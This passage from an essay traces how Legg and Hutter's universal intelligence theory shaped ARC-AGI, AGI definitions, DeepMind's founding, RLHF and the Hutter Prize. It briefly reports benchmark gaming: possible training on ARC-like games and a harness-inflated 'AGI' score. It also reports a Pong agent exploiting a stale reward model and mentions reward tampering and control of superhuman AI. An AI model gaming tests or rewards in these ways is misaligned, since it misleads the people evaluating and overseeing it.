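François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, engaged with the measure more directly in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He quoted Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition as a summary of earlier thinking and split it into two ideas, skill at particular tasks ("achieve goals") and generality ("a wide range of environments"). He argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program's strength may reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

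Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his formula, a system's intelligence rises with the difficulty of generalizing to the tasks it masters and falls with the prior knowledge and experience it needed. He defined these quantities with algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length that also underlies the universal intelligence measure. He also rejected universality as a goal. In his view, intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and the sensible range for comparison is the human one.

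Legg and Hutter's measure addresses part of this criticism. It counts reward from an agent's first cycle in an environment, so slow learners score lower. However, it does not lower an agent's score for knowledge its designers built in, and Chollet's objection to an unlimited range of tasks applies to it in full.

Chollet's paper introduced a benchmark now called ARC-AGI, made of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles around basic concepts that people share, such as objects and counting. The universal intelligence measure had a limited influence on this benchmark. Chollet used its definition of intelligence as a starting point and an example of what to avoid, but his case against testing skill applied equally to chess, Go and Atari, and he could have made it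 without Legg and Hutter. He could also have taken his mathematics from Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. The evidence suggests that he shared vocabulary with Legg and Hutter and engaged with their work most visibly by disagreeing with it.

ARC-AGI has since gone through three versions. The third, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with 135 interactive games that come without instructions. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, an agent has to explore each game, work out its goal and reach it in few moves. The score for a level is

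$$\min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right).$$

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions, an agent scores 25 per cent for needing 20 and 1 per cent for needing 100. Later levels count for more. All the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch.

ARC-AGI-3 resembles the setting of universal AI more closely than the earlier versions did, because an agent must learn about an unknown environment by acting in it. Legg and Veness had criticized the C-Test in 2011 for leaving out exploration, and ARC-AGI-3 filled the same gap in ARC-AGI. But the idea could have come from reinforcement learning and video games alone, so the resemblance does not show influence. The clearest trace of Hutter's work around ARC-AGI is a puzzle solver that one contestant built, inspired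 by Hutter's compression prize.

AI systems improved quickly on both recent versions. The standard set-up gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. A company's own set-up can also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, company's own set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Not yet released | Not yet released |
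| March 2026 | – | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | – |
| July 2026 | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | – |
| September 2026 | – | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2026 | 91.25% (contest entry by Fields Model) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The ARC-AGI-2 figures for the Claude models come from ARC Prize and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The Fields Model entry is an open-source system that runs offline, while the Claude models are commercial products. Four teams passed the 85 per cent threshold for the contest's main ARC-AGI-2 prize. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

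AI companies take these scores seriously. ARC Prize announced five leading laboratories as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3 before its release. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on the standard set-up, the company ran its own version of the test with retained reasoning. The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI later declared an "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent.

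In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation concluded instead that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI, because its games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. With OpenAI's set-up, one version of the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, which the foundation called a major milestone. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

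Laboratories may also prepare for the format. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of similar puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did this.

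ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with humans, so testers don't need to choose a reference machine, but they still have to decide what a system may remember and which tools it may use. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, trails Claude Fable 5.2 by about 11 percentage points on the standard set-up but scores 100 per cent on OpenAI's.

### Legg's move to a human yardstick

Legg himself no longer relies on the formula as a practical standard. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can, and possibly more. To test for it, he would give a system a very broad set of tasks with known human results. If it passed, he would ask people to search for anything that most of them can do and the machine can't. If they kept failing, he would conclude that AGI had probably arrived.

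Legg traced this change to the free choice of reference machine, which he called an unresolved problem. Since somebody has to choose, he thought it most natural to choose something meaningful to people, such as human intelligence in a human-like environment. We know that such intelligence is possible and powerful, and a machine that matched it would transform the economy. He suggested picturing the human standard as a reference machine that gives more weight to the environments people live in.

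Legg had considered a similar idea in 2011, when he and Veness discussed a complex reference machine that would imitate the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often as it does in life. They started with a simple machine because the realistic one was far harder to build. A large collection of human tasks is a more practical way to pursue the same aim.

Legg's account is first-hand evidence that the measure changed one influential person's thinking. He credited his thesis with showing him that intelligence is about performing well across many domains. He also cited a flaw in the formula as a reason for adopting a human standard. But he gave this account 15 years after the thesis, and his other reasons for the human standard, which were economic, philosophical and historical, don't depend on the measure.

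### Rival definitions of AGI

Recent definitions of AGI mostly compare systems with people too. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that Legg co-authored, rates systems by how well they perform and how many tasks they can do. Its five levels range from "emerging" to "superhuman", and the second, "competent", requires a system to perform at least as well as a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for tracking progress towards AGI divides cognition into separate abilities and compares systems with people on each.

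"A Definition of AGI", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025, uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on decades of psychological testing. Each of ten abilities, including reasoning, vision and long-term memory, contributes up to 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5 nearly 60. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, a gap that ordinary benchmarks tended to miss.

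| Approach | Tasks | Weighting | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence measure | All computable environments | Simple environments count more | AIXI, the best possible agent |
| AIQ | Random BF programs | Short programs come up more often | A random agent, which scores zero |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 135 designed games | Later levels count more | First-time human players |
| "Levels of AGI" | Cognitive tasks that people do | No fixed weights | Percentiles of skilled adults |
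| "A Definition of AGI" | Tests of ten human abilities | Every ability counts equally | A well-educated adult |

Only AIQ keeps the measure's distinctive weighting by simplicity. The other approaches share its emphasis on breadth, but psychologists had long tested people on many kinds of task, and Legg and Hutter drew partly on psychologists' definitions of intelligence. That older tradition explains the three human-centred approaches without reference to the formula.

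*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* offers an alternative that is closer in spirit to the universal intelligence measure. It treats generality as a matter of degree, separate from capability. A general system in this sense has a strong bias towards solving easy problems, so it does not fail easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones, as specialised AI often does. Difficulty is important in both approaches, but this one aims to describe how a system's performance varies with difficulty rather than reduce it to one score.

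### The score in "From AGI to ASI"

The measure's most prominent recent appearance is in "From AGI to ASI", which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and later revised to include results from the autumn. Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might develop after it reaches human level and consider four routes to superintelligence (ASI): larger models, new methods, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. For each route, they discuss obstacles such as a shortage of good data.

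Genewein and colleagues use the universal intelligence measure as a scale for comparing AGI, ASI and AIXI. They place AGI at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI far above it. As a rough illustration, ASI should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to solve a problem with 2010 technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is the theoretical end of the scale. Because intelligence is continuous on this measure, they argue that they do not need exact thresholds for AGI and ASI, as long as the two are far apart.

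They do not mean the score literally, so they do not calculate it for any system and instead define AGI and ASI by comparison with people. They acknowledge that critics may consider an average over every computable world irrelevant to AI that has to be useful in the real world. One could limit the tasks to those that interest people now or in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

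The theory does help testers avoid carelessly comparing an untrained AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair comparison would be with the model's architecture and training procedure, or with the finished model after AIXI has received the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, because AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks becomes very broad. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence of a system's position on the universal scale.

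Genewein and colleagues make their forecasts without the universal measure. They multiply yearly growth in hardware performance (about 1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times) to estimate that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold each year. To relate computing power to ability, they use scaling laws, which are trends fitted to the performance of past models, and methods that combine the results of different benchmarks. They are interested in both the measure and "Levels of AGI" as a common language for the discussion.

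Genewein and colleagues say that the measure inspired their definitions and justified leaving them coarse, so by the standards used here it is a documented motivation for this part of their research report. This is a rare recorded case of the measure affecting how people at a leading AI company describe progress. It affected the report's wording, and no test or product depends on that wording.

Hutter, Legg and several of their co-authors have built careers partly on the theory of universal AI, so they had every reason to credit it for modern AI if they could. Their statement that it is arguably not the main driver of modern AI is therefore better evidence than praise from them would be. They would be unlikely to say this if they knew of a strong case for the opposite view.

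However, the words "arguably" and "mainly" leave room for a smaller contribution, and the sentence appears in a discussion of how hard it is to turn the theory into practical algorithms. It doesn't address what led Legg or anyone else to pursue general AI, and it doesn't deal separately with testing. The evidence on testing comes from Legg's own practice. In 2011 he sampled random programs, and by 2023 he was asking what people can do that machines can't.

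## Did researchers trained in the theory carry it into AI companies?

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on universal AI and co-founded DeepMind two years later. Several of Hutter's other students and collaborators later worked there too. One of them, Jan Leike, helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT. These careers are the most direct route by which the theory could have reached industry. But the researchers also brought other knowledge and interests to their jobs, some of which predated their studies, so their careers alone don't show that the theory influenced their work.

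### Legg's path to DeepMind

Around 2000 Legg was a software engineer at Webmind, a New York start-up where Ben Goertzel was trying to build a thinking machine. The company collapsed in 2001. At about that time Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told Patel in 2023 that the book had led him to expect computing power and the world's data to grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could exploit them more and more valuable. He also expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent and has kept to that forecast.

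TIME reports that Legg took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he started a doctorate under Hutter at IDSIA. On this account, he already believed AGI was coming, and that belief led him to the theory. The account is a recollection from two decades later, but his thesis supports it. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) uses hardware estimates to argue that intelligent machines might be feasible. A human cortex has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives $10^{16}$ operations per second. The fastest computer at the time could do a tenth of that. One of Legg's two sources for the estimate was Kurzweil.

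Legg was also interested in the mathematics before he began his doctorate. His thesis reuses parts of a text on Solomonoff induction that he wrote in 1997, three years before Hutter introduced AIXI.

Legg wrote that no method derived from AIXI had entered mainstream use, and that the attempts so far were "a mere shadow of their original founding theory". One chapter of his thesis proves that part of the difficulty is fundamental. A program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself, and beyond a certain complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes it impossible to prove that such a program works. Legg suspected that a breakthrough would come from someone first finding a powerful prediction algorithm, and that theorists would then work out what kind of simplicity it exploited.

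The thesis ends by comparing several ways to build an intelligent machine. Legg considered scaling down AIXI but gave more space to simulating the brain. He thought a single learning mechanism might serve the whole neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for language and planning. In one experiment, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that the brain region for hearing received signals from the eyes, and it learned to process them. Legg also considered evolving intelligent programs, using the universal intelligence measure to select which ones survive, but nobody knew how well that would work.

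After his doctorate, Legg went to University College London, where he worked among neuroscientists. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that he first met Demis Hassabis at the university's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and TIME dates the meeting to 2009. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), they met at a lecture on AI safety. The two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis.

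Without his doctorate, Legg might never have met Hassabis, and DeepMind might not exist in its present form. But the theory he studied would not be the cause, because a doctorate in another branch of machine learning could also have led him to Hassabis.

### What Legg and Hassabis each brought

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) is the fullest history of the company. CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works, reports that he talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed rivals, mentors and an estranged co-founder. The book is therefore probably a better guide to Hassabis's motives than to Legg's.

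Hassabis came to AI through games. He was a chess prodigy, worked on game characters as a teenager and later ran his own studio. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, programming those characters convinced him that hand-written rules would never produce powerful AI. He turned to neuroscience to learn how the brain produces intelligence, and by the end of his doctorate he had settled on building AGI. In 2010, the year DeepMind began, he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake humans. DeepMind (2019) lists the talk as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI".

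Millicosm describes Legg as Hassabis's link to Kurzweil, Hutter and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and these contacts led DeepMind to its first investor. Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", according to a passage of the book quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*. Few researchers would discuss AGI at the time. Legg recalled in the company's podcast, *DeepMind* (2022), that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away, and that some later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

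Legg's convictions affected whom DeepMind hired and what its staff discussed. He told TIME that he often raised the arrival of AGI and its dangers with job applicants, to see whether they could think beyond the technology of the day. By 2023 he had started an internal AGI group with about 600 members, around a quarter of the company's employees. But he traces the forecast behind these convictions to Kurzweil, not to Hutter.

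AIXI more plausibly influenced how Legg defined the company's goal, because he says his emphasis on breadth came from his thesis. In 2011, when asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind's Atari network achieved much of the first part. Legg's answer fits the universal intelligence measure well, but it fits Hassabis's lifelong interest in games just as well, and the two men had by then been working together for over a year. The hypothesis that the neocortex is uniform gave Legg another reason to look for one algorithm that could learn many things.

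Concern about risk came from several people. Legg says he worried about AGI safety well before DeepMind and had discussed it on and off since about 2005 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He found it hard to recruit safety researchers. DeepMind's first, hired in about 2013, would only do the work part-time because he feared that dropping other research would damage his career. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders made independent committee oversight of the use of AGI a condition of the sale. According to the LessWrong review, the leader most eager for such a committee was Suleyman, who had no background in universal AI. Millicosm notes that no oversight committee exists today.

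One practical technique from Legg's doctorate did not make it into the first famous system from DeepMind, his company. Most reinforcement learning methods have a learning rate, a number that controls how far each new experience changes the agent's estimates, and engineers usually set it by trial and error. Legg and Hutter derived a formula that calculates the rate automatically, and Legg lists the resulting algorithm among the efforts to scale AIXI down. In a small maze-like world, it clearly beat a standard method that he had tuned with considerable effort, though each step took about 1.7 times as long. DeepMind's Atari network nevertheless used ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate set by hand. A technical reason was that the formula had been worked out for small tables of values, and Legg had left its extension to large problems for later.

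The theory's part in DeepMind's founding rates as "shared vocabulary" on the grading scale. Legg probably thought about the company's goal in the terms of his thesis, but his clearest statement of this dates from 2023, long after DeepMind had succeeded.

### Who else made the move

Legg hired Hutter, his former supervisor, in 2019. Soon afterwards, Fridman introduced him in *Marcus Hutter* as a senior research scientist at DeepMind. Others from Hutter's circle were already there. In the table, "by" marks a year when the researcher was publishing from the company, so they may have moved there earlier.

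| Researcher | Connection to universal AI | Company | Main work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | Invented AIXI | DeepMind, 2019 | Compression and prediction with neural networks |
| Joel Veness | Co-invented MC-AIXI-CTW | DeepMind, by 2015 | Atari agents, gated linear networks |
| Laurent Orseau | Wrote papers on AIXI-like agents, some with Hutter | DeepMind, by 2016 | Levin tree search, agents that accept interruption |
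| Tor Lattimore | Doctorate under Hutter | DeepMind, by 2017 | Bandit theory, gated linear networks |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate under Hutter | DeepMind, by 2018 | Incentives of AI agents, safety |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate under Hutter, 2016 | DeepMind, by 2017; OpenAI, 2021; Anthropic, 2024 | Learning from human feedback |
| Elliot Catt | Doctorate under Hutter | DeepMind, by 2023 | Self-AIXI, compression with language models |

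Hutter, Catt and Veness have continued to use the theory openly in their research at DeepMind, most visibly in the papers on compression and Self-AIXI. Lattimore is best known for work on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Statisticians began studying these problems in the 1930s, decades before AIXI. The work closest to AIXI has mostly remained in research papers.

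Such a list can be misleading, because someone who worked on AIXI may have been brought into a company for other reasons. David Silver co-authored the first paper on MC-AIXI-CTW and went on to lead much of DeepMind's work on games. But Hassabis knew him from university and had recruited him to his game studio years earlier. According to Millicosm's account, DeepMind turned to him because its Atari project needed an expert in reinforcement learning.

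### Learning from human preferences

The most consequential work by anyone on the list began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Leike lists its authors as Paul Christiano, himself, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Legg and Amodei. Two of the six, Leike and Legg, had written their doctorates under Hutter.

The paper addresses tasks for which nobody can write down a good reward. It is hard to specify a backflip in numbers, for example, but easy to recognize one. Christiano and his co-authors had people judge the behaviour instead, in a loop with three parts that run at the same time:

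1. The agent acts in its environment, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips side by side and picks the one that comes closer to the desired behaviour.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's predictions as its reward.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the totals for two clips, the model's probability that a person will prefer $A$ is

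$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

With totals of 2 for $A$ and 1 for $B$, the model predicts about a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose $A$. If the person chooses $B$, training lowers the model's reward for what happened in $A$ and raises it for what happened in $B$. After enough comparisons, the model can score behaviour that no person has watched.

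A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, most agents fell short of ones trained on the game score. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm, because people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking another car. Across the experiments, people had to judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour.

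The comparisons also had to continue throughout training. When the researchers trained the reward model only on early clips, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

None of the method's parts comes from AIXI. The formula for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 and closely resembles the chess rating system. The agents used standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They had no prior over programs and did not plan by simulating possible futures. Riad Akrour and colleagues had already trained agents from human preferences, and the 2017 paper acknowledges that it follows the same basic approach. Its main advance was to make the approach efficient enough for deep neural networks.

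The method also fills a gap in AIXI, which receives its reward from the environment and whose equation doesn't specify where a good reward should come from. Leike and Legg had both studied AIXI closely, which may have helped them see this problem quickly. But the paper's introduction presents it as a general worry about AI whose objectives differ from people's values, citing Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and a paper led by Amodei. The lead author, Christiano, had come to the subject without studying under Hutter. The method resembles AIXI only in using the framework of agents and rewards, which AIXI itself inherited.

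### Leike at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leike's doctorate was largely about what AIXI cannot do, including the dogmatic priors that make it behave stupidly. He then spent six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*. By his own account in Foresight Institute's *Jan Leike*, he prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind. In 2018 he, Legg, Everitt and three others proposed a wider research programme based on reward models. Half of the six authors were former students of Hutter, the largest share in any of the papers that led towards chatbots.

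Leike was recruiting for DeepMind's safety team in the same year. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said the team most needed people with a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience. He was looking for general technical skill, and his description did not include a background in universal AI.

Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. Researchers there, including Christiano, had already used human preferences to train language models in 2019. Leike and 19 others wrote the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked several answers to the same request, the team trained a reward model on the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored well. The core of the method was the same as in 2017, with written answers in place of clips. People preferred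 the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Leike contributed to this line of work, but its move to language models did not depend on him. It was Christiano who worked on all three stages: the 2017 paper, the 2019 experiments and the InstructGPT paper.

In 2023 Leike and Sutskever began jointly leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, citing safety concerns, and joined Anthropic within weeks. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports that his new work would include methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check. In early 2026 Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* described him as the leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, although MATS's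 page *Jan Leike* calls him its co-leader. He told Transformer that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. This engineering approach relies more on repeated trials with real systems than on proofs about ideal ones.

### Separating the theory from the people

Comparing these seven people with the average AI researcher would not show what the theory contributed, because Hutter attracted people who already cared about superintelligent machines, most clearly Legg. In the 2000s, Hutter was one of the few academics who would supervise a thesis on the subject.

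A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a comparison. Suppose that half of all researchers who cared about AGI before their doctorates go on to work on AI safety, whatever they studied, and that nobody else does. If eight of Hutter's ten students cared beforehand, four of the ten will work in safety. If only ten of 100 other reinforcement learning graduates cared, five of the 100 will. The rates would be 40 and 5 per cent, even though studying the theory had no effect.

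A fair comparison group would be people who finished doctorates in reinforcement learning in the same years, had a similar mathematical background and had shown an interest in AGI before they started. The best candidates would be students whom Hutter accepted but who went elsewhere for reasons such as money or family. The study would compare choices that the theory might affect, such as whether they use priors based on program length, treat compression as a goal or work on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Counting jobs and promotions would mostly measure ability. Nobody appears to have done such a study, and seven people are too few for a firm result. If a fifth of comparable researchers worked on safety, a random group of seven would include at least three safety researchers about 15 per cent of the time.

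Other early DeepMind recruits offer rougher comparisons. In his thesis Legg thanked Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul, young researchers at IDSIA who worked mainly on neural networks and related learning methods. All three later joined DeepMind, and Graves and Wierstra co-authored its first Atari paper in 2013. They shared Legg's institute and many of his colleagues, but not his specialism, and they contributed at least as much to DeepMind's early systems as Hutter's students did. Another early recruit, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had studied under the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reports that Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped back. Legg remains its chief AGI scientist and leads its technical safety teams.

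These cases suggest that DeepMind could find the skills it needed without the theory. They are weaker evidence about safety, where Hutter's former students are more prominent and studying an ideal reward-maximizer could well have changed what they noticed. Legg is cautious even about the whole company's effect. He told Patel that DeepMind had probably sped up progress somewhat, but that good ideas are often "in the air" and much of the progress would have happened before long anyway.

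## Has the theory directed money?

The clearest case is the Hutter Prize, which Hutter funds himself. In August 2006 he offered €50,000 for compressing a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia below the existing record of 18 megabytes, as KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006) reported. In 2020 he raised the sum to €500,000 and switched to a one-gigabyte extract called enwik9. Bowery (2020), in *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, compares its size to the amount a person can read in a lifetime.

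The theory is a documented motivation for the Hutter Prize. In the prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter presents compression combined with decision theory as a foundation for superintelligence, which is AIXI in outline. But the contest pays only for compression, which is older than AIXI.

### The rules and the payouts

Entrants submit a compression program and the archive it produces. The archive has to unpack itself into an exact copy of enwik9 without a network connection or any other outside data. The score $S$ is the size of the program plus the size of the archive. If $L$ is the previous record and $Z$ is the €500,000 fund, the Hutter Prize pays

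$$\text{award} = Z \times \frac{L - S}{L}.$$

In February 2024, Kaido Orav cut the record from 114,156,155 bytes to 112,578,322. The improvement was 1.38 per cent, so he received 1.38 per cent of the fund, or €6,911. An entry must improve on the record by at least 1 per cent, so the smallest award is €5,000.

The fund does not shrink after a payout, so the €500,000 sets the rate of pay, not the total that winners will share. Hutter calculates that payouts would total €500,000 only if people compressed the file to 43 megabytes in steps of 1 per cent. Shannon's lowest estimate of the information in English suggests that humans might compress it to 75 megabytes, which would bring the total to about €223,000.

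Actual payouts have been far smaller. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed these winners in June 2026:

| Year | Winner | File | Total size (bytes) | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 17,073,018 | €3,416 |
| 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 16,481,655 | €1,732 |
| 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 15,949,688 | €1,614 |
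| 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 100 MB | 15,284,944 | €2,085 |
| 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | 1 GB | 115,352,938 | €9,000 |
| 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | 1 GB | 114,156,155 | €5,187 |
| 2024 | Kaido Orav | 1 GB | 112,578,322 | €6,911 |
| 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 1 GB | 110,793,128 | €7,950 |

The awards total €37,895 over 18 years, or about €2,100 a year. After the prize was enlarged, nobody beat the starting record for nearly a year, so from January 2021 Hutter relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day. Margaritov's entry would have won even without this change.

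### How the winners compress Wikipedia

The winning programs belong to the PAQ family of compressors or build on it, so they mix the predictions of many small models. *fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) describes the record holder as of June 2026, which uses 461 models.

Much of their improvement came from knowledge of language. Their program reduces words to their stems and identifies word types such as articles and conjunctions. It then uses the last word's type to select which earlier words to base the next prediction on.

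They also changed the order of the Wikipedia articles, because a compressor that has just processed one article predicts a similar one better. They used a commercial language model from Voyage to turn each article into 1,024 numbers representing its content. They then reduced these to a single number per article, sorted the articles by it and made some adjustments by hand. The entry needed only the resulting order, so the size of Voyage's model did not count against it. Here commercial AI contributed to the prize, the reverse of what Hutter hoped for.

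### Why large language models cannot compete

Large language models are excellent compressors, but the prize counts the size of the program, and these models are many times larger than enwik9. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* works out how much text would justify a larger model. If an extra terabyte of parameters saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, the model has to compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset that extra terabyte.

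Hutter has a good reason for the rule. A model trained on the whole internet may have memorised Wikipedia, and without the rule an entrant could submit a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains the file.

A neural network can avoid most of the penalty by learning as it compresses. It starts untrained, predicts the next piece of text, stores the correction, and then learns from that piece. The decompressor repeats exactly the same learning, so the archive need not contain the trained parameters. *tufazip* (He, 2026) used this method with a 163-million-parameter transformer. The network starts from a smaller trained model of 4.33 megabytes, and the whole package is 105.39 megabytes.

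The prize's computing limits still rule out tufazip. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 graphics processors and more than a week to compress the file, and about as long to unpack it. The prize allows 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processors, and its time limit is about 49 hours on one of the test machines, a laptop. Hutter wants people without expensive hardware to be able to win. He also argues that graphics processors disadvantage ideas that cannot be split into many identical operations.

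These choices make the contest fair and cheap to enter, but they also exclude training huge models on huge amounts of data, the approach that has driven most of the recent progress in AI. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* therefore proposes testing models on future edits to Wikipedia, using a fixed amount of computing. Entrants could then use models of any size, because nobody can memorise text that does not exist yet.

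### What the prize money produced

A second contest helps show how much difference the money made. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks compressors on the same gigabyte of Wikipedia, but pays nothing and sets no comparable limits on hardware. In March 2026 the leading program was nncp, a transformer-based compressor that reduced the text to 107.3 megabytes, 3.5 megabytes less than the prize record. Prize winners held third, seventh and eighth place. People evidently improve compressors without payment, and the prize's main contribution has been to reward those who do so on ordinary computers.

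Progress sped up in 2026. In a message titled *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, Bowery (2026), one of the contest's organisers, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries. Open code probably makes it easier to enter. The submission *cmix-obias*, for example, modifies a program based on Orav and Knoll's. By November, according to Tom's Hardware, a program called cmix-neif 2.0 had reached 89.35 megabytes on Mahoney's benchmark in about 49 hours on four ordinary processor cores. It combines a transformer with hand-built models. If an entry of that size met all the prize's rules, it would earn about €97,000 against the 2024 record, more than twice all the earlier awards combined.

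There is no documented case of a commercial AI product using a prize-winning compressor. Speed is one obstacle, since Orav and Knoll's program took 65 hours to decompress one gigabyte on their machine. Secrecy was another, because the original contest did not require entrants to publish their source code. Hutter worries that the ideas behind the first four awards may be lost.

The commercial benefit Hutter does report is to one entrant's career. Rhatushnyak had no suitable computer when he first entered and cycled about eight kilometres to use one. He later found what Hutter calls a lucrative job at a company in Canada. Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone* noted that Kumar already worked for a trading fund when he won.

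*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* concludes that the contest has had "almost no visible influence on mainstream AI" in 20 years. It suggests that the most lasting contribution may be the two Wikipedia files, which other researchers use as baselines, although Mahoney's benchmark also helped make them familiar. The ARC-AGI puzzle solver inspired by the prize is an exception. The evidence for tufazip is weaker and shows only shared vocabulary. Its developer quotes Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but as one of several perspectives, and submitted the program to Mahoney's benchmark.

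In *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, Bowery (2024) points out that Hutter Prize winners were predicting the next token long before it became fashionable. But GPT's developers took their methods from neural language models that were developed independently of the contest.

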